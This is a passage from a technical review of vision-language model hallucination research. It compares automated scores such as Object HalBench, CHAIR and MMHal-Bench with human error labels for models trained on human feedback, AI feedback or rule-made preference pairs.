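| Faulty MMHal-Bench answers | 50 of 96 | 30 of 96 |

When people checked for false objects, RLHF-V and GPT-4V differed by one answer. On long descriptions, people seem to have found RLHF-V somewhat better, although a difference of six in 50 could be chance. GPT-4V's whole lead comes from the MMHal-Bench questions, where it had 20 fewer faulty answers. Object HalBench contains no such questions, so the reversal is mainly due to the different prompts in each test. On this evidence, someone who wanted a model only for describing photographs would have little reason to prefer GPT-4V.

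The response-level rates also don't account for how much each model writes. Yu and colleagues counted 2.1 times as many object mentions per answer from GPT-4V as from RLHF-V, which they attribute mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model. The two models' mention-level rates are almost equal. If the same ratio holds for the COCO objects in Object HalBench's descriptions, GPT-4V made about twice as many false mentions per description as RLHF-V. Since only a slightly larger share of GPT-4V's descriptions contained any, those that did must then have averaged more false mentions than RLHF-V's.

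The human labels show the same concentration of hallucinations in the worst answers. Yu and colleagues ranked each model's faulty answers by the number of hallucinations they contained. Three quarters of GPT-4V's hallucinations were in the worst 45.6% of its faulty answers. For RLHF-V, three quarters were in the worst 64.6%. In one example, the models were asked to describe a kitchen. RLHF-V wrote three sentences about the walls, cabinets, island, stove and sink. GPT-4V described the cabinets, countertop, floor, lighting and much else, including a range hood and a bottle that weren't there.

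These shares imply a minimum number of errors. GPT-4V had 67 faulty answers, and the less affected group, about 36 of them, contains about a quarter of its hallucinations. Each of those answers has at least one hallucination, so GPT-4V's total is at least about 146. The same reasoning gives at least 115 for RLHF-V, from 81 faulty answers. If the less affected answers had exactly one error each, GPT-4V would have made about a quarter more errors than RLHF-V, despite having 17% fewer faulty answers. Which model hallucinates less would then depend on whether one counts faulty answers or individual errors.

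Another experiment suggests that training a weaker model to match GPT-4V's level of detail can lead it to describe things it can't reliably recognize. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 of GPT-4V's long descriptions, it named 1.8 times as many objects per answer, and the share of answers with a false object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. By the subtraction used above, all 50 of its long descriptions were faulty.

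### Fewer errors in answers that stay faulty

The response-level rate can also understate an improvement. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the number of hallucinated spans fell by 13.8%, but the share of faulty answers fell by only 5.9%. LLaVA started with 118 faulty answers out of 146, so the 5.9% drop was seven answers. Most of the improvement was in answers that had fewer errors after training but still had at least one.

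This matters for any comparison with Object HalBench. By the same subtraction, every one of LLaVA's 50 long descriptions had at least one error. When nearly every description has several errors, training can remove many of them without lowering the human rate. An object-only rate starts lower, and removing one false object is often enough for a description to count as error-free. So some of the difference between the 75.8% and 25.7% reductions may come from the "any error" threshold, even if training reduced every type of error equally. Span counts would help separate the effect of the threshold from real differences between error types, especially if papers reported them next to the number of objects mentioned.

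### LLaVA-RLHF: 38.1% by program, 72.6% by people

Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF with reinforcement learning. Their crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only when they saw no difference in hallucinations. The researchers also gave the reward model captions or written explanations of the image so that it could detect claims that contradicted this text.

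Sun and colleagues did not publish human-marked hallucination rates before and after this training. The human figures come from Yu and colleagues, who tested only the finished model. Its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 38.1%. People found an error in 72.6% of its MHumanEval answers and a false object in 37.7%.

The original LLaVA had 63.0% on Object HalBench and 80.8% on MHumanEval, which would make the relative reductions from LLaVA to LLaVA-RLHF 40% and 10%. These reductions are weak evidence of the effect of human feedback, because LLaVA-RLHF also has a newer language model and had additional fine-tuning on 122,000 examples before its reinforcement learning began.

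The comparison with other models is more useful:

| Model | Object HalBench, response-level rate | Human: false object | Human: any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1% | 37.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 43.8% | 34.9% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 46.3% | 30.8% | 61.0% |

LLaVA-RLHF is the best of the three on the automated score but the worst on both human measures. Unlike GPT-4V's reversal, this one also holds for false objects, so errors that the score doesn't cover can't fully explain it.

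The prompts probably explain much of it. LLaVA-RLHF had 17 more faulty answers than LLaVA 1.5, 13 of them on MMHal-Bench questions. Yu and colleagues observe that it tends to add long extensions when a question needs only a few words. When asked what time a photograph of a kitchen was taken, it wrote three paragraphs and listed bottles, cups, bowls and a potted plant as evidence that it was daytime. InstructBLIP answered in one sentence. A test that asks only for long descriptions can't detect this tendency.

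Sun and colleagues had penalized length to prevent such long answers, but judging by these examples, the penalty was too weak.

The form of the human feedback may also have mattered. Yu and colleagues repeated their training, replacing their corrections with 2,200 of the comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF. On MHumanEval, training on 200 corrected answers gave about the same hallucination rate as training on those 2,200 comparisons. Unlike a comparison, which records only which answer is better overall, a correction identifies the words that were wrong.

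### Counting words instead of answers

An earlier study, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023), measured hallucination by the word, which avoids the all-or-nothing threshold. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images, and ten annotators divided the text into accurate segments, inaccurate segments and "analysis", meaning subjective interpretation. The resulting dataset is called M-HalDetect.

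Gunjal and colleagues used it in two ways. The first, fine-grained DPO, does not need pairs of answers. It applies $g(y)$ from the DPO formula to one segment at a time, given everything before that segment. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta g)$ for an accurate segment and $-\log \sigma(-\beta g)$ for an inaccurate one, so training raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones.

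The second method leaves InstructBLIP unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability $p$ that each sentence is free of hallucinations. They then generated 16 or 64 descriptions of an image and kept the one with the lowest score, a procedure called rejection sampling or best-of-$n$. The score is the average of $-\log p$ over the sentences. A score of zero means that every sentence has an estimated probability of 1, and 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%.

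For the human check, they marked descriptions of 50 other COCO images and calculated the share of words that were accurate, leaving out analysis.

| Model | Method | Reward-model score | Accurate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | None | 0.97 | 71% |
| InstructBLIP | Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored | 0.48 | 83% |
| InstructBLIP | Same, with random sampling | 0.72 | 75% |
| InstructBLIP | Fine-grained DPO, analysis penalized | 0.85 | 70% |
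| InstructBLIP | Same, with random sampling | 1.03 | 58% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 16 | 0.36 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 64 | 0.26 | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | Worst of 64 | 1.76 | 53% |
| LLaVA | None | 0.383 | 80.5% |
| LLaVA | Best of 16 | 0.159 | 83.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl | None | 1.26 | 47.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best of 16 | 0.595 | 70.7% |

Fine-grained DPO cut InstructBLIP's share of inaccurate words from 29% to 17%, a relative reduction of 41%, and best-of-64 sampling cut it to 13%, a reduction of 55%. For mPLUG-Owl, the abstract reports a 57% reduction, but the accuracies in the table imply 44%. None of these percentages is comparable with the 25.7% for RLHF-V, because a word-level rate falls whenever a false phrase is removed.

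Gunjal and colleagues describe the correlation between the reward model's scores and human accuracy as "clear and strong" but give no coefficient. The 12 rows above yield a correlation of about −0.91, where −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a perfectly straight line as the score rises. Leaving out the deliberately bad "worst of 64" row gives −0.92, so that row doesn't explain the correlation. However, the 12 rows come from only three models under different settings, so they aren't independent. The reward model also learned from the same kind of annotation that the human check used, so such close agreement is less surprising than it would be for a score developed separately.

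A high correlation also didn't make the score a reliable guide to the size of an improvement. Picking the lowest-scoring of 16 descriptions cut LLaVA's score by 58%, but cut its share of inaccurate words by only 15%. The two percentages are only loosely comparable because the score is not a rate. Still, some mismatch is to be expected, since picking the lowest-scoring description guarantees a lower score but improves accuracy as judged by people only to the extent that the score is accurate for those particular descriptions.

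When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as an error during training, the reward model's score improved from 0.97 to 0.85 (lower is better), while accuracy as judged by humans slipped from 71% to 70%. A one-point drop on 50 images is not evidence of harm, but the human check did not show the improvement that the score did. They explain that InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Training against that sentence makes the model more likely to continue, and it may run out of true things to describe.

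They also noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic after training and perhaps less precise. Their accuracy measure would not capture this, because a vague description can be entirely accurate. They recommend the reward model for early choices between training settings but don't consider it a robust replacement for human annotation.

### Experts who compared two trained models

In a study by Fu and colleagues, three specialists in multimodal hallucination compared answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions from two versions of LLaVA-1.6, one trained with ordinary DPO and the other with CHiP. They judged the two equal on 63.5% of the questions and preferred CHiP on 24%, which leaves 12.5% for DPO. CHiP therefore won about 66% of the questions where they had a preference. The paper gives a figure of 31.6% for those questions, which does not fit its other percentages.

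On Object HalBench, CHiP's response-level hallucination rate was 4.9%, against 11.0% for DPO, a relative reduction of 55%. The experts also preferred CHiP, by 23 to 12, but that result is much less decisive. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time. The two results can't be compared directly because the prompts were different, and a preference can't be converted into a hallucination rate because the preferred answer may still contain errors. The experts also treated false objects as more serious than wrong attributes, which should have favored CHiP, since Object HalBench counts false objects. Even so, they saw no difference between the two models on almost two thirds of the questions.

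## What did people find in models trained on AI feedback or rule-made pairs?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have instead used labels from another model or pairs generated by a fixed rule. Human checks matter more for the resulting models because people did not choose or correct the training answers. If the labelling model misses some kind of error, training won't discourage that error, and an automated metric that also misses it won't reveal the problem.

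Most of the human evaluation results for such models come from *RLAIF-V*, which Yu and colleagues first posted in May 2024 and later revised. They reported human labels of responses to the 146 MHumanEval prompts for their own two models and several systems trained by other groups.

### How RLAIF-V labels its pairs

The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings and a different random seed each time. The answers share a style, so a better and a worse one should differ mainly in accuracy. A language model splits each answer into single claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "Three cups stand beside a bowl" becomes "Do three cups stand beside a bowl?" A labelling model then looks at the image and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no". The score of an answer $y$ is

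$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{\,c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}\big|$$

where $c$ is a claim. An answer with no rejected claims scores zero, and each rejected claim costs one point. Yu and colleagues keep up to two pairs of answers with different scores for each prompt and train on them with DPO. They do this four times, with 4,000 prompts a round and new answers from the latest version of the model, because a fixed set of pairs gradually stops resembling what the model writes.

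They trained two models this way. LLaVA 1.5 7B (seven billion parameters) used labels from the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and OmniLMM (12 billion parameters) labelled its own answers.

Counting rejected claims is not the obvious choice. Suppose one answer makes ten claims and the labelling model rejects two, while another makes four claims and it rejects one. Counting prefers the second answer, but the share of rejected claims is lower in the first (20% against 25%). Yu and colleagues tried both rules and had people check the results:

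| Scoring rule | Pairs that people agreed with | Object HalBench, response-level rate | Human: any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 96.7% | 13.3% | 41.8% |
| Share of rejected claims | 83.3% | 27.1% | 53.4% |

With counting, the Object HalBench rate is 51% lower, but the human rate is only 22% lower. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, object that counting may teach a model to assert less, or to fill its answers with correct but irrelevant statements. A response-level rate can't rule that out, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The first version of *RLAIF-V* offers some evidence against the objection, reporting that the smaller model's score rose from 59.7 to 64.9 on LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations, descriptions and reasoning.

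### Before and after training

The two versions of the paper report different rates, even for the models before training, so it is worth setting them side by side.

| Model | Version | Object HalBench, response-level rate | MMHal-Bench, GPT-4's grades | Human: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | First | 53.6% → 8.5% (−84.1%) | 51.0% → 29.2% (−42.7%) | 65.1% → 37.7% (−42.1%) |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Current | 54.5% → 10.5% (−80.7%) | 63.5% → 32.3% (−49.1%) | 67.1% → 44.5% (−33.7%) |
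| OmniLMM 12B | First | 12.2% → 3.3% (−73.0%) | 36.5% → 29.2% (−20.0%) | 50.7% → 29.5% (−41.8%) |
| OmniLMM 12B | Current | 19.4% → 4.5% (−76.8%) | 36.5% → 32.3% (−11.5%) | 52.7% → 35.6% (−32.4%) |

People found a real improvement in both models, larger than the 25.7% for RLHF-V, and VQAv2 fine-tuning does not confound the comparison here. In every row, the relative reduction on Object HalBench is still about twice the reduction people found.

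The results look different in percentage points. In the current version, LLaVA's rate fell by 44.0 points on Object HalBench and 22.6 points in the human check. OmniLMM's fell by 14.9 and 17.1 points, so it improved slightly more in the human check. OmniLMM started with so few false objects that a modest absolute drop was a large relative one.

GPT-4's grades don't follow this pattern. They improved more than the human labels for LLaVA in the current version, and much less for OmniLMM.

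Most of the excess for LLaVA comes from the untrained model's higher starting rate. Between the two versions of the paper, that model's MMHal-Bench rate rose from 51.0% to 63.5% (from 49 to 61 of the 96 answers), while the human rate rose by only three answers out of 146. If the current version had kept the earlier starting rate, GPT-4's grades would show a reduction of 37%, close to the human 34%. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got 57% in their own test of LLaVA 1.5 7B and list 54% from earlier work. A reduction on MMHal-Bench is therefore hard to interpret when the grades before and after training may come from different grading runs.

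The small improvement GPT-4 found for OmniLMM could be due to chance. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 35 answers before training and 31 afterwards, while people, who checked a larger set, found them in 77 and then 52. The hallucination rate fell about 13 percentage points more in the human labels than in GPT-4's, but with independent samples of these sizes, the 95% margin on that difference is about 17 points. The prompts also differed, because people labelled 50 long descriptions that GPT-4 did not grade, and much of the improvement may have been in those descriptions.

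It is possible to check whether GPT-4's grades for LLaVA fit the human labels. MHumanEval contains all 96 MMHal-Bench questions. Suppose people would have agreed with GPT-4 on the number of faulty answers among them. Subtracting those from the human totals leaves the faulty long descriptions:

| Faulty answers, current version | LLaVA before | LLaVA after |
|---|---|---|
| All 146, by people | 98 | 65 |
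| The 96 questions, by GPT-4 | 61 | 31 |
| The remaining 50 long descriptions | 37 | 34 |

Training would then have made only three more descriptions error-free, while the share with a false object on Object HalBench fell from more than half to about a tenth. That could happen if nearly every description also had some other mistake. It seems more likely that GPT-4 was too strict with the untrained model, too lenient with the trained one, or both. The first version's figures are easier to believe, with 46 faulty descriptions before training and 27 after.

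The paper also claims that a model can end up more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. People found errors in 78 of LLaVA-NeXT's answers (53.4%) and in 65 of the answers (44.5%) from the smaller model trained on its labels. This is plausible because LLaVA-NeXT only had to check single claims to label the data, which is easier than writing an accurate description.

The other claim, "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness", is in the title. GPT-4V had 67 faulty answers. The 7B model had 55 in the first version but has 65 in the current one, so its lead has shrunk to two answers. The 12B model's current lead of 15 answers is better evidence, but it is still just inside the margin of error for two independent samples.

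A third result favours AI feedback over human feedback, but the comparison has two weaknesses. When Yu and colleagues trained on the human corrections from RLHF-V, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 28.5%, compared with 10.1% for AI-labelled pairs on the same prompts. They relied on Object HalBench and AMBER's yes-or-no questions for this comparison, with no human labels. The human corrections were also at a disadvantage. None of the corrected answers came from LLaVA 1.5 7B, and 67.5% came from Muffin and the original LLaVA. Yu and colleagues found that those two models' scores across MMHal-Bench's eight question types had a slightly negative correlation with LLaVA 1.5's, so corrections of their mistakes may not cover the mistakes that LLaVA 1.5 makes.

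### When the object score approaches zero

A rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench means that only about 13 of the 300 descriptions contain a false object. Further training can lower that rate by at most 4.5 points, however much it improves everything else.

Yu and colleagues had the trained 12B model write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the best-scoring one. The share of answers that human checkers found faulty fell from 35.6% to 29.5% (from 52 answers to 43), but the Object HalBench rate stayed at 4.5%. The object score alone would have shown no benefit from the extra computation.

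Two independent samples of 146 answers could differ by nine through chance. GPT-4's comparisons on RefoMB, a benchmark from the same group, show a difference in the same direction, with an accuracy win rate of 62.9% against 58.1% on the development set. This agreement makes a real improvement more plausible.

The object score separates models poorly even before it gets this low. In the first version's table, five systems have Object HalBench rates between 12.2% and 14.5%:

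| System | Object HalBench, response-level rate | Human: any error |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 55.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B, before training | 12.2% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% |
| MiniGemini 34B | 14.5% | 59.6% |

The object rates span 2.3 points, or about seven descriptions in 300, while the human rates span almost 14 points, or 20 answers in 146. As the previous section showed for GPT-4V, part of this difference comes from the short questions that Object HalBench lacks.

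Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that common object hallucination "is mostly eliminated", and they built RefoMB partly for that reason. But developers still use the older scores. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports results on both Object HalBench, with the same 80 kinds of object, and AMBER's description task. If a strong model's score on Object HalBench fell from 4.5% to 3%, it would have produced four or five fewer faulty descriptions, too few to show that one training method is better than another.

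### Pairs made by rules

Developers can use a rule to create a worse answer instead of having someone judge existing ones. They may insert a false statement into a sound answer, or distort the image so that the model is more likely to make a mistake. For example, adding "and a spoon" to a correct description of two cups and a bowl produces a rejected answer with a known error. The method takes little work, but the model learns to avoid the errors that the rule inserts, which may not be the ones it makes by itself.

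POVID and HA-DPO are two systems of this kind. Both start from LLaVA 1.5 7B, so their results can be compared directly:

| Measure | LLaVA 1.5 7B | POVID | HA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 54.5% | 48.1% | 39.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, GPT-4's grades | 63.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| AMBER, correct yes-or-no answers | 73.5% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| Human: any error | 67.1% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

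All three automated measures improved with POVID. On AMBER, the share of wrong answers fell by more than a third, and POVID's F1 reached 87.4, the same as GPT-4V's. Yet people found errors in 99 of POVID's 146 answers, one more than for the untrained model and 32 more than for GPT-4V.

One plausible explanation is that training on inserted falsehoods teaches a model to reject false statements presented to it, which is what AMBER questions test. This would not necessarily change how the model describes an image unprompted. A model that answers "yes" too readily could also raise its AMBER score just by answering "no" more often.

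POVID may still have reduced hallucinations despite the human result. With 146 answers, the 95% margin on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so the human check could have missed an improvement as large as the 6.4 points on Object HalBench. Because each label covered a whole answer, the check could also have missed a fall in the number of errors per answer. But the human labels do make it unlikely that POVID's free-form answers improved nearly as much as AMBER's F1 suggests.

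HA-DPO reduced errors more in the human check than in GPT-4's. The human count of faulty answers fell from 98 to 78, a 20% reduction that is just outside the margin of error. GPT-4's count fell from 61 to 58 of 96, or by 5%. If the untrained model's rate is taken from the first version of *RLAIF-V* instead (51.0%), both HA-DPO and POVID look worse than the model they started from. Someone who relied on MMHal-Bench could have rejected HA-DPO, and someone who relied on AMBER could have preferred POVID, but both would have been bad choices according to the human labels.

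GPT-4 may have marked some of HA-DPO's sound answers as hallucinated. The subtraction used above gives 20 faulty long descriptions after training (78 minus 58). At HA-DPO's Object HalBench rate of 39.9%, about 20 of the 50 descriptions should contain a false object. Both figures can be right only if every faulty description has a false object and none has just a wrong color, count or position, which is unlikely. Judge model errors are common enough to explain these figures. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes a manual review of MMHal-Bench results from training experiments. The reviewers disagreed with about 20% of the scores and found both missed hallucinations and sound answers marked as faulty.

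The size of the automated gain also depends on who does the training. Ye and colleagues report that, for LLaVA 1.5 7B, training on HA-DPO's preference data raised the Object HalBench hallucination rate slightly, from 47.8% to 49.3%, while training on POVID's lowered it to 31.8%. In Yu and colleagues' table, HA-DPO does much better than POVID on the same benchmark. The human labels apply only to the models that Yu and colleagues tested, so they can't show which dataset is better in general.

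### Labels from GPT-4V

Silkie is Qwen-VL-Chat trained on GPT-4V's ratings of answers that 12 models wrote to more than 80,000 instructions. GPT-4V rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations, so reducing hallucinations was only part of the aim.

The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 40.4% to 27.1%, a relative reduction of 33%. The rate on MMHal-Bench, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 38.5% to 32.3%, a relative reduction of 16%. The rate found by human checkers fell from 61.0% to 54.1%, a relative reduction of 11%, but this is a difference of only ten answers and is within the margin of error.

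If closely related models label the training pairs and grade the results, the trained model may learn what the grader scores highly as well as what is accurate, so GPT-4's grades here call for caution. Silkie's figures show no strong sign of this, since the gap between 16% and 11% could easily be due to chance. The concern applies equally to *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025), which used GPT-4 to identify wrong answers and write the corrected versions for training. GPT-4 is also the standard grader for MMHal-Bench, one of the benchmarks.

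### Eight systems in order

The current version of *RLAIF-V* gives human and automated results for eight systems trained on feedback, not counting the runs that choose among 16 answers. They are the two RLAIF-V models, HA-DPO, POVID, Silkie, RLHF-V, LLaVA-RLHF and AMP-MEG, another model from outside the group. A rank correlation shows how closely an automated score reproduces the human order. With $n$ systems and $d$ as the difference between a system's two ranks,

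$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The value is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table ranks seven of the systems from lowest to highest hallucination rate.

| System | Human: any error | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 35.6% (1) | 4.5% (1) | 32.3% (2) |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 44.5% (2) | 10.5% (2) | 32.3% (2) |
| HA-DPO | 53.4% (3) | 39.9% (6) | 60.4% (6) |
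| Silkie | 54.1% (4) | 27.1% (4) | 32.3% (2) |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% (5) | 12.2% (3) | 51.0% (4) |
| POVID | 67.8% (6) | 48.1% (7) | 56.2% (5) |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% (7) | 38.1% (5) | 62.5% (7) |

For Object HalBench, the squared differences are 0, 0, 9, 0, 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 18. That gives $\rho = 1 - 108/336$, or 0.68. For MMHal-Bench, where three systems share a rank, $\rho$ is about 0.70. Adding AMP-MEG changes the correlations to about 0.64 and 0.71, respectively.

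With only eight systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.1 to 0.9 for Object HalBench and about zero to 0.9 for MMHal-Bench, so these data can't show which score agrees better with human judgment.

The correlations also depend heavily on the two RLAIF-V models, which are first or joint first on nearly every measure. Among the other five systems in the table, $\rho$ is 0.10 for Object HalBench and 0.40 for MMHal-Bench. Object HalBench ranked the clear winners at the top, but its order for the rest barely matched the human ranking. Some of that mismatch means little, because HA-DPO, Silkie and RLHF-V are only three answers apart in the human check.

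The larger weakness is that the systems started from different models. Qwen-VL-Chat had fewer faulty answers than LLaVA 1.5 7B before either received preference training, so a ranking of finished systems mixes the effect of training with the quality of the starting model. Relative reductions from each system's own starting point avoid this:

| System | Starting model | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | Human |
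|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 80.7% | 49.1% | 33.7% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | OmniLMM | 76.8% | 11.5% | 32.4% |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 26.8% | 4.9% | 20.4% |
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat | 32.9% | 16.1% | 11.3% |
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 11.7% | 11.5% | −1.0% |

Object HalBench does much better on this test, matching the human order except that Silkie and HA-DPO are swapped, for a correlation of 0.9. RLHF-V, with reductions of 75.8% and 25.7%, fits the same order. The correlation for MMHal-Bench is only about 0.4. Object HalBench overstated the reduction in every case, but larger automated reductions usually went with larger human ones.

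Five or six systems is still a very small sample, and two of them share a training method. The group that built both RLAIF-V models and RLHF-V also produced all the human rates. If annotators knew which answers came from their colleagues' models, they could have judged those answers more leniently, improving the human results of the same systems that Object HalBench favors.

### Preferences instead of counts

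Some other studies report human results alongside automated ones, but the human results don't yield a hallucination rate. Ye and colleagues had annotators rate 500 captions from various models to validate a new automated score that checks separate statements. They then used the same idea to train LLaVA 1.5 7B, and its Object HalBench rate fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. The human ratings support the scoring method but don't show how many errors the model made before and after that training.

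Those ratings also provide an outside test of RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim scoring, which correlated with them at only 0.35. Yet people found clear improvements in the models trained with that scoring. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues were interested in the completeness of captions as well as their accuracy, and RLAIF-V's score does not measure completeness.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked domain experts to choose between two trained models. They had trained Bunny, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 of Silkie's comparisons. When they removed every image from the training data, ordinary DPO achieved a similar or slightly better MMHal-Bench score. A model can evidently improve its score on this benchmark from the wording of the preferred answers alone.

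Their method, mDPO, adds pairs in which the question and the answer are the same but the image differs. With $m$ as the original image, $m'$ as a version with much of the visual information removed, and $g$ as defined for DPO, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w \mid m) - g(y_w \mid m')\,]\big)$$

The model can lower this loss only by making the good answer more dependent on the image. Another term penalizes making the good answer less probable than it was at the start of training.

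| Model | MMHal-Bench, GPT-4's grades | Object HalBench, response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny with DPO | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny with mDPO | 42% | 27.0% |

The experts judged mDPO's answer to be as good as DPO's or better on 89% of the MMHal-Bench questions, and worse on the other 11%. Both automated scores also favored mDPO. But the 89% combines wins with ties, so mDPO's advantage could be anywhere from slight to overwhelming. When experts compared CHiP with DPO, wins and ties together came to 87.5%, but they preferred CHiP on only 24% of the questions.

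The experts compared only Bunny's answers. With ordinary DPO, LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 65%, while its rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. The automated scores therefore leave it unclear whether DPO helped LLaVA. A human check of LLaVA's answers would have been more informative than one of Bunny's, because mDPO had already scored better on both automated metrics for Bunny.

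## Which errors do object-counting scores miss, and which do they invent?

For all six systems that people checked before and after training, Object HalBench showed a larger relative reduction in hallucinations than the human checks did. An object-counting score can miss a real error or flag a correct statement, and either mistake can distort the reduction it reports.

Take an invented photograph of a child in an orange shirt playing a drum on a park bench. One dog sleeps nearby. A goose stands beside a bottle, but neither COCO's labels nor people's captions mention the bottle. A model writes:

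> A man in an orange shirt plays a guitar on a bench. Two dogs run nearby, and a duck stands beside a bottle. It would be a good day to fly a kite.

| Word in the caption | In the image | CHAIR's word-matching program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | A child | Converts both to "person" | Missed error |
| "orange" | An orange shirt | Takes the color for the fruit and finds no such label | False alarm |
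| "guitar" | A drum | Skips the word, which is not on its list | Missed error |
| "bench" | A bench | Finds the label | Correct |
| "Two dogs" | One dog | Finds the label "dog" | Missed error |
| "run" | The dog is asleep | Ignores verbs | Missed error |
| "duck" | A goose | Converts both to "bird" | Missed error |
| "bottle" | A bottle | Finds no label | False alarm |
| "kite" | No kite, and the caption doesn't claim one | Finds no label | False alarm |

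The program counts seven listed objects and flags three, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 42.9%. All three flags are wrong, and the program misses all five of the caption's actual errors. If training makes the model leave out the shirt's color and the sentence about the kite, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ falls to 20% (one in five). That is a 53% relative reduction, but the caption still contains all five errors. Scoring rarely goes this badly on real captions, but researchers have documented each kind of failure.

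### From words to objects

CHAIR's program matches words with little regard for context. Rohrbach and colleagues made an exception for two-word names, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog, but many other false matches remain. *ALOHa*, a 2024 paper by Petryk, Chan and colleagues, mentions the adjective "orange", which the program can mistake for the fruit. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) left the word out of all its analyses for this reason. The same paper also describes a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people. The program would flag "people", although the caption does not claim that anyone is there. The program would also wrongly flag "cat" in a caption that correctly quotes the word from a shirt.

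Cautious wording can also cause false alarms. In an example from Petryk and colleagues, a caption mentions a "chair or table", and CHAIR flags the table as if the caption had claimed there was one. A program that only matches words would presumably also flag the dog in "there is no dog on the sofa".

Object HalBench avoids some of these mistakes by using ChatGPT instead of word matching. But a score that uses a language model can still be limited to a fixed list. *OVFact* (2025) notes that THRONE also uses a language model to read captions but looks only for predefined categories.

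CHAIR's synonym list also causes it to miss hallucinations. In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (2023), Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues show a picture of a goose that a model calls a duck. Both words map to "bird", so CHAIR accepts the caption. It also accepts "man" for a child. Petryk and colleagues found the same problem with "father" in a caption for a picture that shows only children.

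### Errors outside the list

COCO's 80 categories leave out many everyday objects, including shoes and guitars. In another example from Ben-Kish and colleagues, a model names scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat. CHAIR checks only the scissors, so the score would be the same if the other four were hallucinations.

A longer list would still cover only objects. The corrections that Yu and colleagues collected to train RLHF-V give an idea of how much that leaves out. Annotators corrected about 3,700 segments in Muffin's answers:

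| Type of error | Share of corrected segments |
|---|---|
| Object | 41.2% |
| Position | 20.3% |
| Number | 16.5% |
| Attribute | 10.0% |
| Action | 5.3% |
| Other | 6.8% |

Of the corrected segments, 58.8% were not object errors, so a CHAIR-type score can detect at most the remaining 41.2%. The actual share is lower because some of the false objects are not on the score's object list. If training removed three quarters of the false objects and no other errors, the total number of errors would fall by only 31%.

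The percentages depend on how researchers classify errors. Chen and colleagues treat a wrong number as an object-level error, which would raise the object share to 57.7%, but CHAIR would still miss the wrong numbers. The mix could also be different after preference training, which the model had not yet had when it made these errors.

As the kitchen description showed, CHAIR misses a wrong position or number as long as the object is present. It also misses the error when a red car is described as blue or a seated man as running. If a caption gives a shop's "Bakery" sign as "Barber", CHAIR misses that too, because there is no listed object to check.

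CHAIR misses extra instances of a real object, which is easy to overlook because they seem like object errors. If a caption puts one person on the left and another on the right, but only the first exists, CHAIR finds "person" in the labels and accepts both. In a similar example from Yu and colleagues, InstructBLIP was asked about a photograph of a black dog watching television. It added several other dogs and gave locations for three. CHAIR would accept them all because the picture does contain a dog. LLaVA-RLHF's answer for the same photograph added two people, two remotes, a chair and a bowl. CHAIR could detect all of these if the photograph's labels and captions included none of them.

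The human check of RLHF-V showed that position and number errors are still common after preference training. It is less clear how often trained models invent objects outside the list, because MHumanEval does not separate listed objects from unlisted ones.

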